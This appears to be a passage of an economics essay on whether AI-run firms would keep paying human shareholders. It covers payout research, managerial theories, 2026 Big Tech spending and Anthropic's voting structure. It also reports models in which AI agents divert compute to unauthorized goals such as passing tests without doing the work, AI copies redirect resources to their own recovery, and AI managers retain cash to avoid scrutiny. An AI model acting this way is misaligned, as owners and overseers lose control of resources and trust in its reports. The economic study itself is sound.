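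If each generation has a 5 percent chance of a shock, the service takes 10 percent of a copy's resources, accuracy is 95 percent and h is 1, the switch comes when ζ passes 9. At that point, the share of copies serving people drops from about 45 percent to zero, and the lineage redirects the resources they used, about 4.5 percent of its total, to its own recovery.

This result rests on several assumptions:

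- Copies inherit their lineage's policy, and each decides independently whether to serve people.
- Shocks come at random, with the same probability in every generation.
- People help only after shocks, and their accuracy and capacity to restore a copy stay fixed.
- The productivity of self-repair is also fixed. Lo and Zhao find out what happens at different values, but don't explain how it would improve.
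- Serving people costs at least as large a fraction of resources as the probability of a shock.

People can change the outcome by rewarding service in normal times. In a version of the model without investment in self-repair, selection favors serving people all the time if the expected extra reward covers the cost of serving. With 95 percent accuracy and a 10 percent cost, the reward has to be about 11 percent of what a copy normally produces. Benefits that reach every lineage equally don't have this effect, because lineages that don't serve people get them too.

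Lo and Zhao's lineages have no shareholders and pay no dividends, so the model is only an analogy for Pueyo's firms. But it suggests why a firm might keep paying people under heavy competition. Investors who have received dividends may provide new capital after a disaster, much as rescuers help lineages in the model, though a firm with a large enough reserve would not need them. Lo and Zhao also show that AIs can stop serving people even if they get no better at repairing themselves, because each AI gets less human help as the AI population grows and the total amount of help stays fixed. Human investors would lose influence in a similar way if their savings became small compared with the capital of firms that finance themselves.

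### How strong would selection have to be?

The hypothetical firm that introduced Pueyo's argument earned 10 percent on its capital and paid out 4 percent, so it grew by 6 percent a year. Suppose that firms like it hold 99 percent of all business capital, and that otherwise identical firms that pay out nothing hold the rest. If no firm can raise outside money, the firms that pay out nothing grow 4 percentage points faster a year, and the paying firms' share of capital falls to half in about 124 years. If the paying firms can replace their payouts by selling shares, at a cost of 5 percent of the money raised, the gap is 0.2 points and the same decline takes about 2,500 years.

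A higher return can make up for either gap. Competition would therefore eliminate payouts only if the firms making them had no lasting productivity advantage and found outside money very expensive or impossible to get. Pueyo's assumption of extreme technology satisfies the first condition but not the second. Even if both held, winning firms with human shareholders would still count as human wealth.

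An ownerless company would depend most on keeping its earnings, because it has no shares to sell. Apart from loans and gifts, it can grow only from its own profit. If it earns 10 percent a year on its capital and keeps everything, it grows by 10 percent a year. A rival with shareholders could earn the same return, pay out 4 percent of its capital and sell new shares worth 10 percent of it. After fees of 5 percent on the new money, the rival would grow by 15.5 percent a year for as long as investors kept buying.

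## Do firms that keep more of their earnings grow faster?

The examples of competing firms assumed that each dollar a firm keeps earns as much as the dollars already in it. Real firms may run out of good projects. If a firm raises no outside money and its existing business goes on earning what it did before, its earnings grow at the rate

g = b·r,

where b is the retention ratio, the fraction of profit that the firm keeps, and r is the return on its new investments.

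Suppose two firms each have $1 billion of capital and earn $100 million a year. The first keeps 90 percent of its profit but can find only projects that earn 4 percent, so its earnings grow by 3.6 percent a year. The second pays out half its profit and invests the rest at 12 percent, so its earnings grow by 6 percent a year. After twenty years, the first firm has more capital, about $3.57 billion compared with $2.84 billion. But it earns $203 million a year, while the second earns $321 million. If investors value both firms at the same multiple of earnings, the second is worth almost 60 percent more.

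A firm that keeps all its earnings can outgrow one that pays out half, even if its new projects are fairly poor. Its return on them only has to be more than half the other firm's, so it needs just over 6 percent to outgrow the rival above. If its shareholders could earn 8 percent elsewhere, a firm that reinvests everything at 7 percent is wasting their money, yet its earnings grow faster than the rival's.

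### Payout and growth in the American market

In the late 1990s, American companies were paying out an unusually small part of their profit, and some Wall Street strategists expected fast growth as a result. Their reasoning used a standard formula in which the expected return on shares is

payout ratio × (earnings/price) + growth.

When shares cost 15 times earnings, cutting the payout ratio from 50 to 25 percent lowers the dividend yield by 1.7 percentage points. If the expected return stays the same, growth has to rise by 1.7 points.

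Two fund managers, Arnott and Asness (2003), in *Surprise! Higher Dividends = Higher Earnings Growth*, checked this against American data from 1871 to 2001. They divided the previous year's dividends by the previous year's earnings, leaving out buybacks, and compared the result with growth in earnings per share over the next ten years, after inflation. The shares were those of the S&P 500 index and its predecessors. For ten-year periods that began between 1946 and 1991, they found the opposite of what the strategists expected:

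| Payout ratio at the start | Average growth a year | Worst period | Best period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −0.4% | −3.4% | 3.2% |
| Second quarter | 1.3% | −2.4% | 5.7% |
| Third quarter | 2.7% | −1.1% | 6.6% |
| Highest quarter | 4.2% | 0.6% | 11.0% |

In the postwar data, a payout ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with growth about 2.5 points a year faster, whereas the formula predicts growth about 0.7 points slower. In the data from before 1946, the same difference in payout ratio was associated with growth only about 0.9 points faster.

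The ten-year periods overlap so much that they provide little independent evidence. A new one starts every month, so neighboring periods share 119 of their 120 months. Arnott and Asness adjusted their statistics for the overlap but acknowledge that 55 years contain only slightly more than five independent observations. They also checked five-year growth in every 30-year span since 1871 and found that higher payouts went with faster growth in all of them.

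### Three explanations

Arnott and Asness offer three explanations of the pattern. Managers with too much cash may spend it on bad projects because they like running a big company. Managers may also know more than investors about future earnings and, because they hate to cut a dividend, pay a large one only when they are confident. Or earnings may have dropped temporarily and then recovered.

Suppose companies normally earn $10 a share and pay a dividend of $5. In a recession, earnings fall to $6 but managers keep the dividend at $5, which raises the payout ratio from 50 to 83 percent. If earnings are back at $10 ten years later, they have grown by 5.2 percent a year. In a boom, earnings rise to $15 and the dividend stays at $5, which lowers the payout ratio to 33 percent. If earnings are back at $10 ten years later, they have shrunk by 4 percent a year. In this example, high payout ratios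 come before fast growth even though dividends have no effect on earnings.

To test for this, Arnott and Asness added other measures of whether earnings were unusually low, such as current earnings divided by their average over the past 20 years. In the data after 1946, the payout ratio kept nearly all its predictive power. It also worked when they used payout ratios from a year earlier. But they concede that the payout ratio may itself be the best measure of how far earnings are from normal. Owen Lamont's *Earnings and Expected Returns* (1998) similarly concluded that the ratio helps to forecast returns because it captures the temporary part of earnings.

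Evidence from abroad also points towards temporary dips in earnings. In *International Evidence on the Payout Ratio, Earnings, Dividends, and Returns* (2006), ap Gwilym, Seaton and colleagues found that high payout in 11 national markets preceded faster growth in earnings but slower growth in dividends. A payout ratio returning to normal would produce this combination. If the ratio falls from 80 to 50 percent over ten years, earnings must outgrow dividends by 4.8 percent a year, whatever the companies do with their money.

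The best evidence that companies waste retained earnings comes from a test by Arnott and Asness that doesn't use earnings per share. They found that when American companies retained more, investment rose across the economy, and that high investment preceded slow growth. When investment was higher by 1 percent of national output, output grew about 0.36 percentage points a year more slowly over the next decade. The test avoids distortion from temporary dips in profit, but it covers only about five decades.

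### Growth per share without growth

Since the early 1980s, American companies have gradually replaced dividends with buybacks, which eventually exceeded dividends, according to Morningstar Magazine (2017). If one counts only dividends, a company that switches to buybacks appears to retain more of its earnings. Its earnings per share also grow faster because it has fewer shares. If a firm with constant total earnings and shares priced at 15 times earnings spends a quarter of its profit on buybacks, it retires about 1.7 percent of its shares each year. Its earnings per share then rise by about 1.7 percent a year, which is the extra growth the strategists' formula requires, even though its total earnings haven't grown.

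Buybacks should therefore hide a link between high payout and fast growth instead of creating one. Arnott and Asness found a link of almost the same strength before and after 1980.

Over longer periods, the relationship seems to reverse. In *The Shiller CAPE Ratio*, Siegel (2016) reports that dividends fell from 65.6 percent of earnings in 1871–1945 to 49.5 percent in 1946–2014, while real growth in earnings per share rose from 0.68 to 3.07 percent a year. Siegel attributes part of the faster growth to buybacks, while Philosophical Economics' *A New-and-Improved Shiller CAPE* attributes it to greater reinvestment. The change in growth is also smaller than these figures suggest. Financial Advisor's *CAPE Fear* objects that earnings were deeply depressed in 1945, which lowers growth before that year and raises growth after it. Trend growth, which depends less on the choice of end dates, was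 0.8 percent before the war and 1.8 percent afterwards.

Shareholders gained almost nothing from the change. The real return on American shares was 6.68 percent a year in the first period and 6.72 percent in the second. Faster growth in earnings per share replaced dividends as a source of return, much as Miller and Modigliani would have expected.

### Individual companies

A relationship that holds for the whole market may not hold for single firms. One firm can double its investment without affecting returns elsewhere, but if every firm does so, they compete for the same workers, sites and customers. Pueyo's argument is about one firm outgrowing another, so the evidence for it must come from individual companies.

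Zhou and Ruland (2006), in *Dividend Payout and Future Earnings Growth*, used American company data from 1950 to 2003 to compare payout with earnings growth over the next one, three and five years. They controlled for factors including size, profitability, debt, past earnings growth and growth in assets. Companies with high payout again tended to have faster earnings growth, and this held when they adjusted for buybacks. They also used each company's market value relative to its assets as a sign of its growth prospects. The link between payout and earnings growth was strong among companies with poor prospects, as one would expect if such companies waste the cash they keep.

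Huang, You and Lin (2009), in *Dividend payout ratios and subsequent earnings growth*, repeated the analysis with companies listed in Taiwan between 2000 and 2004. They got the same result from 1,900 observations of profitable companies that paid dividends in cash or shares, but the relationship disappeared when they added 493 observations with abnormal payout ratios. They consider those ratios meaningless because a company that loses money has no profit to divide. That is a fair objection to the ratio, but excluding those observations means the result doesn't describe companies in general. Their main sample also left out companies that paid no dividends, which matter most for Pueyo's argument.

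The evidence for private information is mixed too. Arnott and Asness mention one study that found changes in companies' dividends did little to predict earnings growth, and another that found the changes did contain information about future profitability.

### Fast expansion and low returns

Even if retaining earnings makes a firm bigger, its owners may not get richer at the same rate. *Asset Growth and the Cross‐Section of Stock Returns* (Cooper, Gulen and Schill, 2008) found that companies whose total assets had grown fastest later gave their shareholders unusually low returns, a pattern known as the asset growth effect. *Dissecting the Asset Growth Anomaly* (Fu, 2014) reports the main figures, which cover American shares from 1968 to 2003. The risk-adjusted return over the following year was 9.1 percent for the tenth of companies with the slowest asset growth and −10.4 percent for the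 tenth with the fastest. Weighting companies by market value reduces the gap from 19.5 percentage points to 8.4. *The Asset Growth Effect in Stock Returns* (Cooper, Gulen and Schill, 2015) found that the gap lasts for up to five years.

Growth in total assets is a poor measure of reinvested profit, however. Cooper, Gulen and Ion (2018) explain in *The Use of Asset Growth in Empirical Asset Pricing Models* that a company that spends cash on a machine shows no growth in assets, while one that can't sell its inventory may show a lot. Much of the fastest growth also came from outside money. Assets at a typical company in Fu's fastest-growing group rose by 125 percent in a year, and new shares and debt supplied about 105 of those points, so at most a sixth of the growth could have come from retained earnings.

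Effects are smaller for capital spending itself. *Investment, financing activities and the predictability of stock returns* cites a 2004 finding by Titman, Wei and Xie that the 20 percent of companies with the largest increases in spending underperformed by 0.127 percent a month, or about 1.5 percent a year.

Fu thinks that missing data and an already known effect of raising outside money explain the asset growth effect. Many shrinking companies fail and leave the stock exchange, and the standard data file usually omits the terrible returns of their last month, which makes slow growers look better than they were. Among fast-growing companies, researchers already knew that those that raise a lot of outside money do badly afterwards. Once Fu corrected for both, asset growth no longer predicted returns. But Cooper, Gulen and Ion still found a strong effect in data that ran to June 2016, and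 it remained after they controlled for new share issues.

The effect looks weaker in recent work than it first did. *Overshooting the Coordinate* (2026) finds clear differences in return between companies with low and high asset growth when it adjusts only for market risk (p = 0.003), but not when it also adjusts for company size, valuation and recent price trends (p = 0.16). Many similar patterns have faded over the decades. A study of 204 of them, summarized in LeCompte's *Why Stock Anomaly Returns Fade*, linked 61 percent of the decline to shares becoming easier to trade.

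Low returns after fast expansion may be another sign of waste. Fu cites one study that found the effect was stronger in badly governed companies, but also an international study that found no relation between the effect and how well a country protects investors. Investors may instead have expected too much. An abstract in Alpha Architect's *What Is behind the Asset Growth and Investment Growth Anomalies?* (2015) reports that when assets grow fast across the whole market, analysts make more optimistic forecasts and earnings disappoint more often. The low returns could also occur without anyone making a mistake. When investors will accept low returns, more projects are worth doing, so companies expand and their shareholders later receive the low returns they had accepted.

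Low returns also don't show that earnings grew slowly, since a growing company can still be a bad investment if its price is too high. Earnings growth and returns can move separately across countries. ap Gwilym and colleagues found that payout ratios were of little use for predicting returns outside the United States. *Dividend Policy & Stock Returns* (Swedroe, 2018) describes a study by Haim Mozes of 20 countries from 1999 to 2016, in which markets with lower payouts had higher long-run returns.

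The growth gap depends more on returns than on company size. A foundation that had owned only the fastest-expanding companies in these data would have fallen behind other investors who spent as little as it did, even while its companies doubled their assets.

### Would retention slow down firms run by AI?

If temporary dips in earnings explain most of the link between payout and growth, the link is not evidence that retention slows a firm's growth, whether people or AI systems run the firm. Dips also couldn't produce the link among firms that never pay dividends, because their payout ratio is zero whatever they earn.

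The explanation based on private information works only if managers know more than their investors and are reluctant to cut dividends. AI managers might well know more, but a company without owners has no shareholders to reassure.

Firms waste retained earnings only when their managers value size and good projects are scarce. AI managers could easily value size too, especially if competition selects them for making firms grow. A long supply of high-return projects would remove the scarcity. If new investments earned 30 percent, a firm that kept 90 percent of its profit would grow by 27 percent a year, and one that paid out half would grow by 15 percent. Zhou and Ruland's finding about growth prospects suggests that today's evidence is least informative about firms with many such projects. But the supply might not last, since a firm that retains more uses up its best projects sooner.

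An AI manager that wanted only to increase its firm's wealth could still use the firm's profit to buy shares in other companies, so it would never have to accept a project that earned 4 percent when the stock market offered 8. Only a manager that cared about the size of its own operations would choose the worse project.

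## Can shareholders make growth-minded managers pay out cash?

Human managers often care about the size of their operations because their pay and standing tend to rise with it. Shareholders who would rather have the cash are usually too scattered to insist on getting it. Around 1960, several economists built theories of the firm on this conflict. They disagreed mainly about what restrains such managers.

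### Theories of firms that pursue size

William Baumol, in *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959), proposed that large firms maximize sales, as long as profit stays high enough to satisfy shareholders. Suppose a firm makes its largest possible profit, $1,600 million, on sales of $2,400 million. If shareholders would accept $1,575 million, the managers can cut the price and raise sales to $2,475 million. Sales rise by about 3 percent and profit falls by 1.6 percent, which shareholders might never notice.

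Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that the supply of experienced managers limits how fast a firm can grow in any one year, but not how large it can eventually become. Only people who have worked together inside the firm know it well enough to plan its expansion. The firm can hire new managers, but the existing ones have to train them, which takes time away from planning.

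In *The New Industrial State* (1967), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that power in big companies had passed to the "technostructure", the specialists whose knowledge goes into a decision. An owner can't easily overrule a plan that combines the work of dozens of engineers, lawyers and market researchers. The technostructure needs enough profit to pay a steady dividend and to fund the company's investment without having to answer to bankers. Beyond that minimum, it pursues growth. Pueyo's picture of the growth-seeking corporation comes partly from Galbraith, and a company run by AI systems that no shareholder can follow would fit Galbraith's description better than General Motors did. But Galbraith didn't explain what determines the minimum profit.

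### Marris's model

In *The Economic Theory of "Managerial" Capitalism* (1964), Robin Marris argues that managers want their firm to grow because they gain pay and power mostly by rising inside an expanding organization. They also want to keep their jobs. To grow, a firm needs both customers and capital. It finds customers by launching new products, but launching them faster makes more of them fail and spreads its managers thinner, which lowers its return on capital. It gets capital mainly by retaining profit.

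A simplified version leaves out debt and new shares. A firm with capital K earns a return p and grows at a rate g. It has to reinvest g·K a year, so it can pay out (p − g)·K. If investors discount future cash at a rate i, the shares are worth (p − g)·K/(i − g), and the valuation ratio is

v = (p − g)/(i − g).

Suppose i is 10 percent, and that growth lowers the return according to p = 14 − 0.1·g², with everything in percent.

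| Growth a year | Return on capital | Payout ratio | Valuation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.0% | 100% | 1.40 |
| 2.3% | 13.5% | 83% | 1.45 |
| 4% | 12.4% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 6% | 10.4% | 42% | 1.10 |
| 7% | 9.1% | 23% | 0.70 |
| 7.8% | 7.8% | 0% | 0 |

Shareholders do best when the firm grows at 2.3 percent. The managers would like 7.8 percent, the fastest growth the firm can finance by itself, but at that rate it would never pay shareholders anything and its shares would be worthless. Takeovers stop managers before growth gets that high. Someone who bought the firm while it was growing at 7 percent would pay 70 cents for each dollar of capital and, by cutting growth to 2.3 percent, raise its value to $1.45.

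Buying a firm is expensive, which gives managers some freedom. If the premium and fees add 30 percent to the market price, a takeover is profitable only when the valuation ratio is below about 1.12. Managers can then safely grow the firm at 5.9 percent, more than twice the rate shareholders want. If legal defenses raise the extra cost to 100 percent, the safe rate rises to 7 percent. In Marris's model, the cost of a takeover largely determines how much of its profit a firm pays out.

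The economist Ajit Singh studied takeovers of British companies and found that the threat of takeover was a weak constraint on managers. In *Take-overs, Economic Natural Selection and the Theory of the Firm* (1975), he reported that a large, unprofitable company had a better chance of staying independent than a small, profitable one. This undermines Marris's constraint, because managers who fear a takeover may be able to escape it by growing.

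### If AI managers loosen Penrose's limit

Penrose's limit depends on how long people take to learn a business and to trust one another. A copy of an AI manager would start with everything the original knew, so a firm could double its management overnight. It would still need customers who want its new products and someone to build its factories. Fitzgerald reports in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion in October because capacity from other companies was arriving late.

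In the example above, suppose AI managers halve the cost of growth, so that p = 14 − 0.05·g². With the same 30 percent takeover cost, managers can grow at 8.6 percent instead of 5.9. But the best growth rate for shareholders also rises, from 2.3 to 5.5 percent, and their preferred payout ratio falls from 83 to 56 percent. The gap between the growth rates the two sides want narrows slightly.

If the cost of growth fell by more than 60 percent, the firm's value under the formula would be highest when it grew almost as fast as the discount rate, and shareholders would want nearly everything reinvested. (In a whole economy of such firms the discount rate would rise, so the formula can't be taken literally there.) A low payout ratio at an AI-run firm is therefore poor evidence that shareholders have lost control of its managers. Shareholders and managers would be in conflict again once the good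 projects ran out and managers kept expanding anyway.

### Free cash flow and ways to force it out

Michael Jensen's *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) argues that shareholders and managers conflict most over payouts when a firm has large free cash flow, meaning more cash than it can invest in good projects. Paying out that cash leaves managers with fewer resources to control, and they will face questions from investors when they next need money. If they keep it, they tend to spend it on poor projects or on buying other companies.

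Debt binds managers to pay out cash more firmly than a promise of bigger dividends, which they can break later. Suppose a firm with $80 million of free cash flow a year borrows $800 million at 8 percent and spends all of it buying back its own shares. Shareholders get the $800 million immediately, and $64 million of each year's cash has to go to lenders, who can take the firm to court if it doesn't pay. Jensen specified that the firm must not keep the money it borrows. A company that borrows to build more plant owes the same interest but pays none of the borrowed money to its shareholders.

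Growth-minded managers rarely pay out cash voluntarily, so outsiders have to push them. In a hostile takeover, a buyer bypasses the managers and offers to buy shares directly from shareholders. In a leveraged buyout, investors buy the whole company with mostly borrowed money, which the company must then repay from its future cash. Activist funds spend less. They buy a small stake, often between 5 and 10 percent, and campaign for a larger payout, a change of strategy or a sale of the company.

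In *The Effects of Management Buyouts on Operating Performance and Value* (1989), Steven Kaplan studied 76 large buyouts completed between 1980 and 1986 in which managers took part. He found that operating income rose over the next three years while capital spending fell, so the companies produced more cash. Among companies that were later sold or listed again, value had typically risen by 77 percent more than the market. Those cases probably overstate the typical gain from a buyout, since owners find it easier to sell a successful company.

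### Oil companies, lawsuits and activist funds

Jensen's main evidence came from the oil industry. Oil prices had risen roughly tenfold in the 1970s, which gave the companies enormous cash flows but also cut demand. They had more wells and refineries than they needed, yet they kept exploring. Jensen cited an analyst's estimate that each dollar spent on exploration in the early 1980s yielded oil and gas worth only 60 to 90 cents. Companies also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil acquired the owner of the department store chain Montgomery Ward, and Exxon went into office equipment.

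Takeovers ended much of this. By Jensen's count, shareholders gained over $17 billion from three mergers alone, in which Chevron bought Gulf, Texaco bought Getty and DuPont bought Conoco. Without waiting for a bid, Atlantic Richfield borrowed to buy back about a quarter of its shares and cut its exploration budget, and its market value rose by about 30 percent.

Jensen's oil evidence is weakened by his choice of an industry in which everyone could already see the waste. Owen Lamont's *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997) provides a cleaner test by examining oil companies' non-oil businesses, such as chemical plants and shops, after oil prices fell in 1986. Cheaper oil should not have made a shop a worse investment, but oil companies cut spending on these businesses compared with the rest of those industries. The cuts fell mostly on units that the rest of the company had been subsidizing, which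 suggests that managers had been spending the oil money because they had it.

In *What Do Firms Do with Cash Windfalls?* (1994), Olivier Blanchard, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer studied 11 American companies that won or settled large lawsuits. The money didn't improve the companies' prospects, which were mostly poor, so managers acting for shareholders would have paid out most of it, but few did. They spent much of it on acquisitions, many of which turned out badly, and several companies borrowed more despite the extra cash. The economists concluded that the managers were trying to keep their firms independent and themselves in charge. Eleven companies are too few to measure how common this is, but because the cash came from lawsuits, the study rules out the usual alternative explanation, that companies have cash because they have good projects.

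The best-known study of activism is *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (2008), by Alon Brav, Wei Jiang, Frank Partnoy and Randall Thomas. They studied about 1,000 American campaigns between 2001 and 2006. The targets' shares beat the market by about 7 percent in the weeks around the announcement and didn't give up the gain over the following year. The funds got all or part of what they asked for in two thirds of cases. Afterwards the targets paid out more cash to shareholders and replaced their chief executives more often.

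Later studies disagree on how much of this was improvement. Robin Greenwood and Michael Schor found in *Investor Activism and Takeovers* (2009) that the gains came from targets that were later bought, while those that stayed independent earned no unusual returns. In *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (2015), Lucian Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang followed about 2,000 campaigns for five years and found better performance with no later reversal. Ed deHaan, David Larcker and Charles McClure replied in *Long-Term Economic Consequences of Hedge Fund Activist Interventions* (2019) that the long-term gains came from the smallest fifth of targets, worth $22 million on average. Returns on the rest were slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. The targets' profits recovered, but so did those of similar companies that had done equally badly and had no activist.

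The dispute matters less for payouts, because nobody in it denies that activists can get companies to pay out cash. They disagree about whether activists make companies more valuable, which is most in doubt for large companies, where AI wealth is likely to be.

### How managers keep the pressure away

Companies learned to defend themselves in the 1980s, mainly with the poison pill, which lets every other shareholder buy new shares at a deep discount if a raider buys more than a set fraction of the company. If a raider owns 20 million of 100 million shares, and the others buy one new share for each share they hold, the raider's stake drops from 20 percent to 11 percent. Few raiders trigger a pill, so the board can make them negotiate with directors instead of with shareholders. In 2011 a Delaware court let the board of Airgas, a seller of industrial gases, use a pill to block a $70-a-share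 cash offer that many shareholders wanted. Four years later the company agreed to sell itself for $143 a share, so the board was right to refuse in that case.

Founders can shut out raiders more completely by issuing two classes of shares and keeping the one with more votes per share. The journalist Cory Weinberg reports that Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15 percent of its shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 41 percent of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years.

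Such structures make managers harder to remove, but they don't always lead companies to pay out less. Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009) that the more insiders' votes exceeded their ownership, the less outside shareholders valued each dollar of the firm's cash, as Jensen would predict. But *Corporate Payout Policy in Dual-Class Firms* (2014), by Bradford Jordan, Mark Liu and Qun Wu, found that dual-class companies paid out more than similar companies with one class of shares, perhaps to reassure investors who couldn't vote the managers out. Lichtenberg also cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies with several classes beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because founders of the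 most promising companies were able to demand more control.

Shareholders who can't outvote a founder can sue, and in one case it worked. Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends so that he could expand his factories and cut the price of cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued, and in 1919 Michigan's supreme court ordered the company to pay out $19.3 million. But the court refused to stop the expansion, and later courts have nearly always left decisions about dividends to directors.

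A company that pays for its own growth also escapes the threat that investors will refuse to fund a manager they distrust. Dual-class companies pay out more, perhaps to reassure investors, but a firm that will never sell another share has less reason to reassure them. Galbraith's technostructure valued retained earnings because they removed this pressure from investors, and an AI manager that wanted to avoid scrutiny might value them for the same reason.

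### Spending and payouts in 2026

The largest AI companies are moving away from that kind of independence. Fitzgerald counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their plans for the whole year grew as it went on:

| Company | Planned for 2026, in January | Planned for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|
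| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

The four spent about $250 billion in 2024. Counts of five companies usually add the software company Oracle, as in Gibson (2026), *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence*. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the 2026 total for five technology companies at up to $828 billion.

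*הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* (פדובה, 2026), an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that five companies had invested $557 billion since the start of the year, more than their operations had brought in. Microsoft had just raised $25 billion from investors, and Amazon's free cash flow was negative. The rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta's debt to negative and expects the company to run $71 billion short of cash in 2027. In *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, Ehsan (2026) expects the gap between spending and incoming cash to force choices that hurt shareholders.

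Reinvestment had begun to displace buybacks before this. Meta's quarterly reports show its buybacks falling from $13.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $3.2 billion in the third and nothing in the fourth. Alphabet's fell from about $62 billion in 2024 to about $46 billion in 2025. Dividends held up better. Meta kept paying the dividend it had introduced in 2024, and Microsoft raised its dividend by 10 percent in September 2025. Amazon had no payouts to cut, since it has never paid a dividend and last bought back shares in 2022.

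But payouts were never large enough to fund the boom. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together paid out roughly $145 billion in 2024. The four companies' capital spending will have risen by about $480 billion between 2024 and 2026, so ending all dividends and buybacks would have covered less than a third of the increase. Growing profits and borrowing had to cover the rest. As a group, the five biggest spenders now invest more than their operations bring in, so they have to pay shareholders by borrowing, issuing new shares or drawing on savings.

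But Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, paid out about $41 billion in the year to January 2026, up from about $34 billion the year before. Money that Meta reinvests in chips becomes revenue for Nvidia, and part of it reaches Nvidia's shareholders. One firm's payout ratio can therefore collapse without an equal fall in what the whole business sector pays to people, which is the quantity in Pueyo's equation.

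None of this shows whether the money is well spent. Newspapers use "free cash flow" to mean operating cash flow minus all capital spending. Jensen's definition subtracts only spending on projects that earn their cost of capital, so a company with negative free cash flow by the newspapers' definition could have a great deal of it by Jensen's and be wasting it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that investors' fears about the spending helped reduce the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, by $1 trillion in late October.

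If a company's share price falls, a raider may try to take it over. But Zuckerberg can outvote any raider at Meta, and size protects even companies without a controlling founder. Buying a $1 trillion company at a 30 percent premium would take $1.3 trillion. By comparison, the largest share offering in history, in November 2026, raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Lenders may have more influence for now, because Meta will need them if S&P's forecast is right. But they will use it to protect their loans, which could mean asking for smaller payouts.

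### What Anthropic's shareholders can decide

The company that made that offering, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has gone further than Meta in separating ownership from votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes five classes:

- Class A, which the public can buy, carries one vote a share and a claim on the company's profits.
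- Class N carries the same claim but normally no votes. Its holders are mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google.
- Class F is a single share that belongs to a company owned by the seven founders. It has 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits.
- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake. It elects a majority of the board and has no claim on profits.
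- Class E gives employees votes on a few matters and no claim on profits.

Selling more Class A shares doesn't reduce the founders' 50.1 percent of the votes, and Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the founders and the trust can together elect every director. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote. Even someone who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9 percent and couldn't replace the board, so in Marris's terms, no valuation ratio is low enough for a takeover to succeed.

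The seven founders hold this power with only about 10 percent of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a public benefit fund, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares, and each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F share votes the way the Class A holders do, and it disappears once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, because they can overrule the trust with the employees' support.

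Buyers of Anthropic's Class A shares are unlikely to receive dividends soon, which is normal for a young company. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026) relays a social media post's claim that the filing rules out dividends in the near future, and Mowshowitz titles a section of his commentary on the filing "There Will Be No Dividends". Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against other people's interests and a public purpose. This would make a lawsuit like the Dodge brothers' even harder to win.

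At present Anthropic has little free cash flow to pay out. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and commitments to buy $895.4 billion of computing power. Those commitments equal 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion before the share sale. Anthropic may well need to raise money from investors again, so they still have influence because they can refuse to buy its shares. If the spending paid off, they would lose that influence just as Jensen's conflict over free cash flow began. The voting terms they accepted in 2026 would then determine who won.

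Anthropic's structure prevents its shareholders from overruling its founders and trustees, who are all human. If the founders and trustees ever handed decisions about profit to an AI system, the shareholders couldn't reverse that either. The shares would still count as human wealth as long as investors expected them to pay cash eventually.

### Could owners discipline an AI manager?

The economist Gabor Pinter has modeled owners who can't control how AI agents use their firm's computers. In Pinter (2026), *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, each agent divides the firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as passing performance tests without doing the job. The agent values the firm's profit, but it also values its score on the other task, which is worth nothing to the owner. It diverts capacity until the expected profit from one more unit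 of useful work equals the extra score from one more unit of diversion:

m·Π = ψ/(b₀ + b).

Here b is the capacity diverted, Π is the profit from another unit of useful work, and ψ and b₀ determine how attractive the score is. The agents' diversion also risks a disaster that would destroy part of every firm's output. The fraction of profit that owners can expect to keep is m.

Suppose a firm has 100 units of capacity, ψ is 15, b₀ is 5 and Π is 1. With no risk of disaster, m is 1 and the agent diverts 10 units. Two forces can then change diversion in opposite directions. When agents everywhere divert capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable. If Π rises to 1.1, diversion drops to 8.6 units. But if there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that destroys half of output, m falls to 0.9 and diversion rises to 11.7 units, because the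 disaster would reduce the profit but not the score. Pinter shows that the second force can create two stable outcomes, with low and high diversion.

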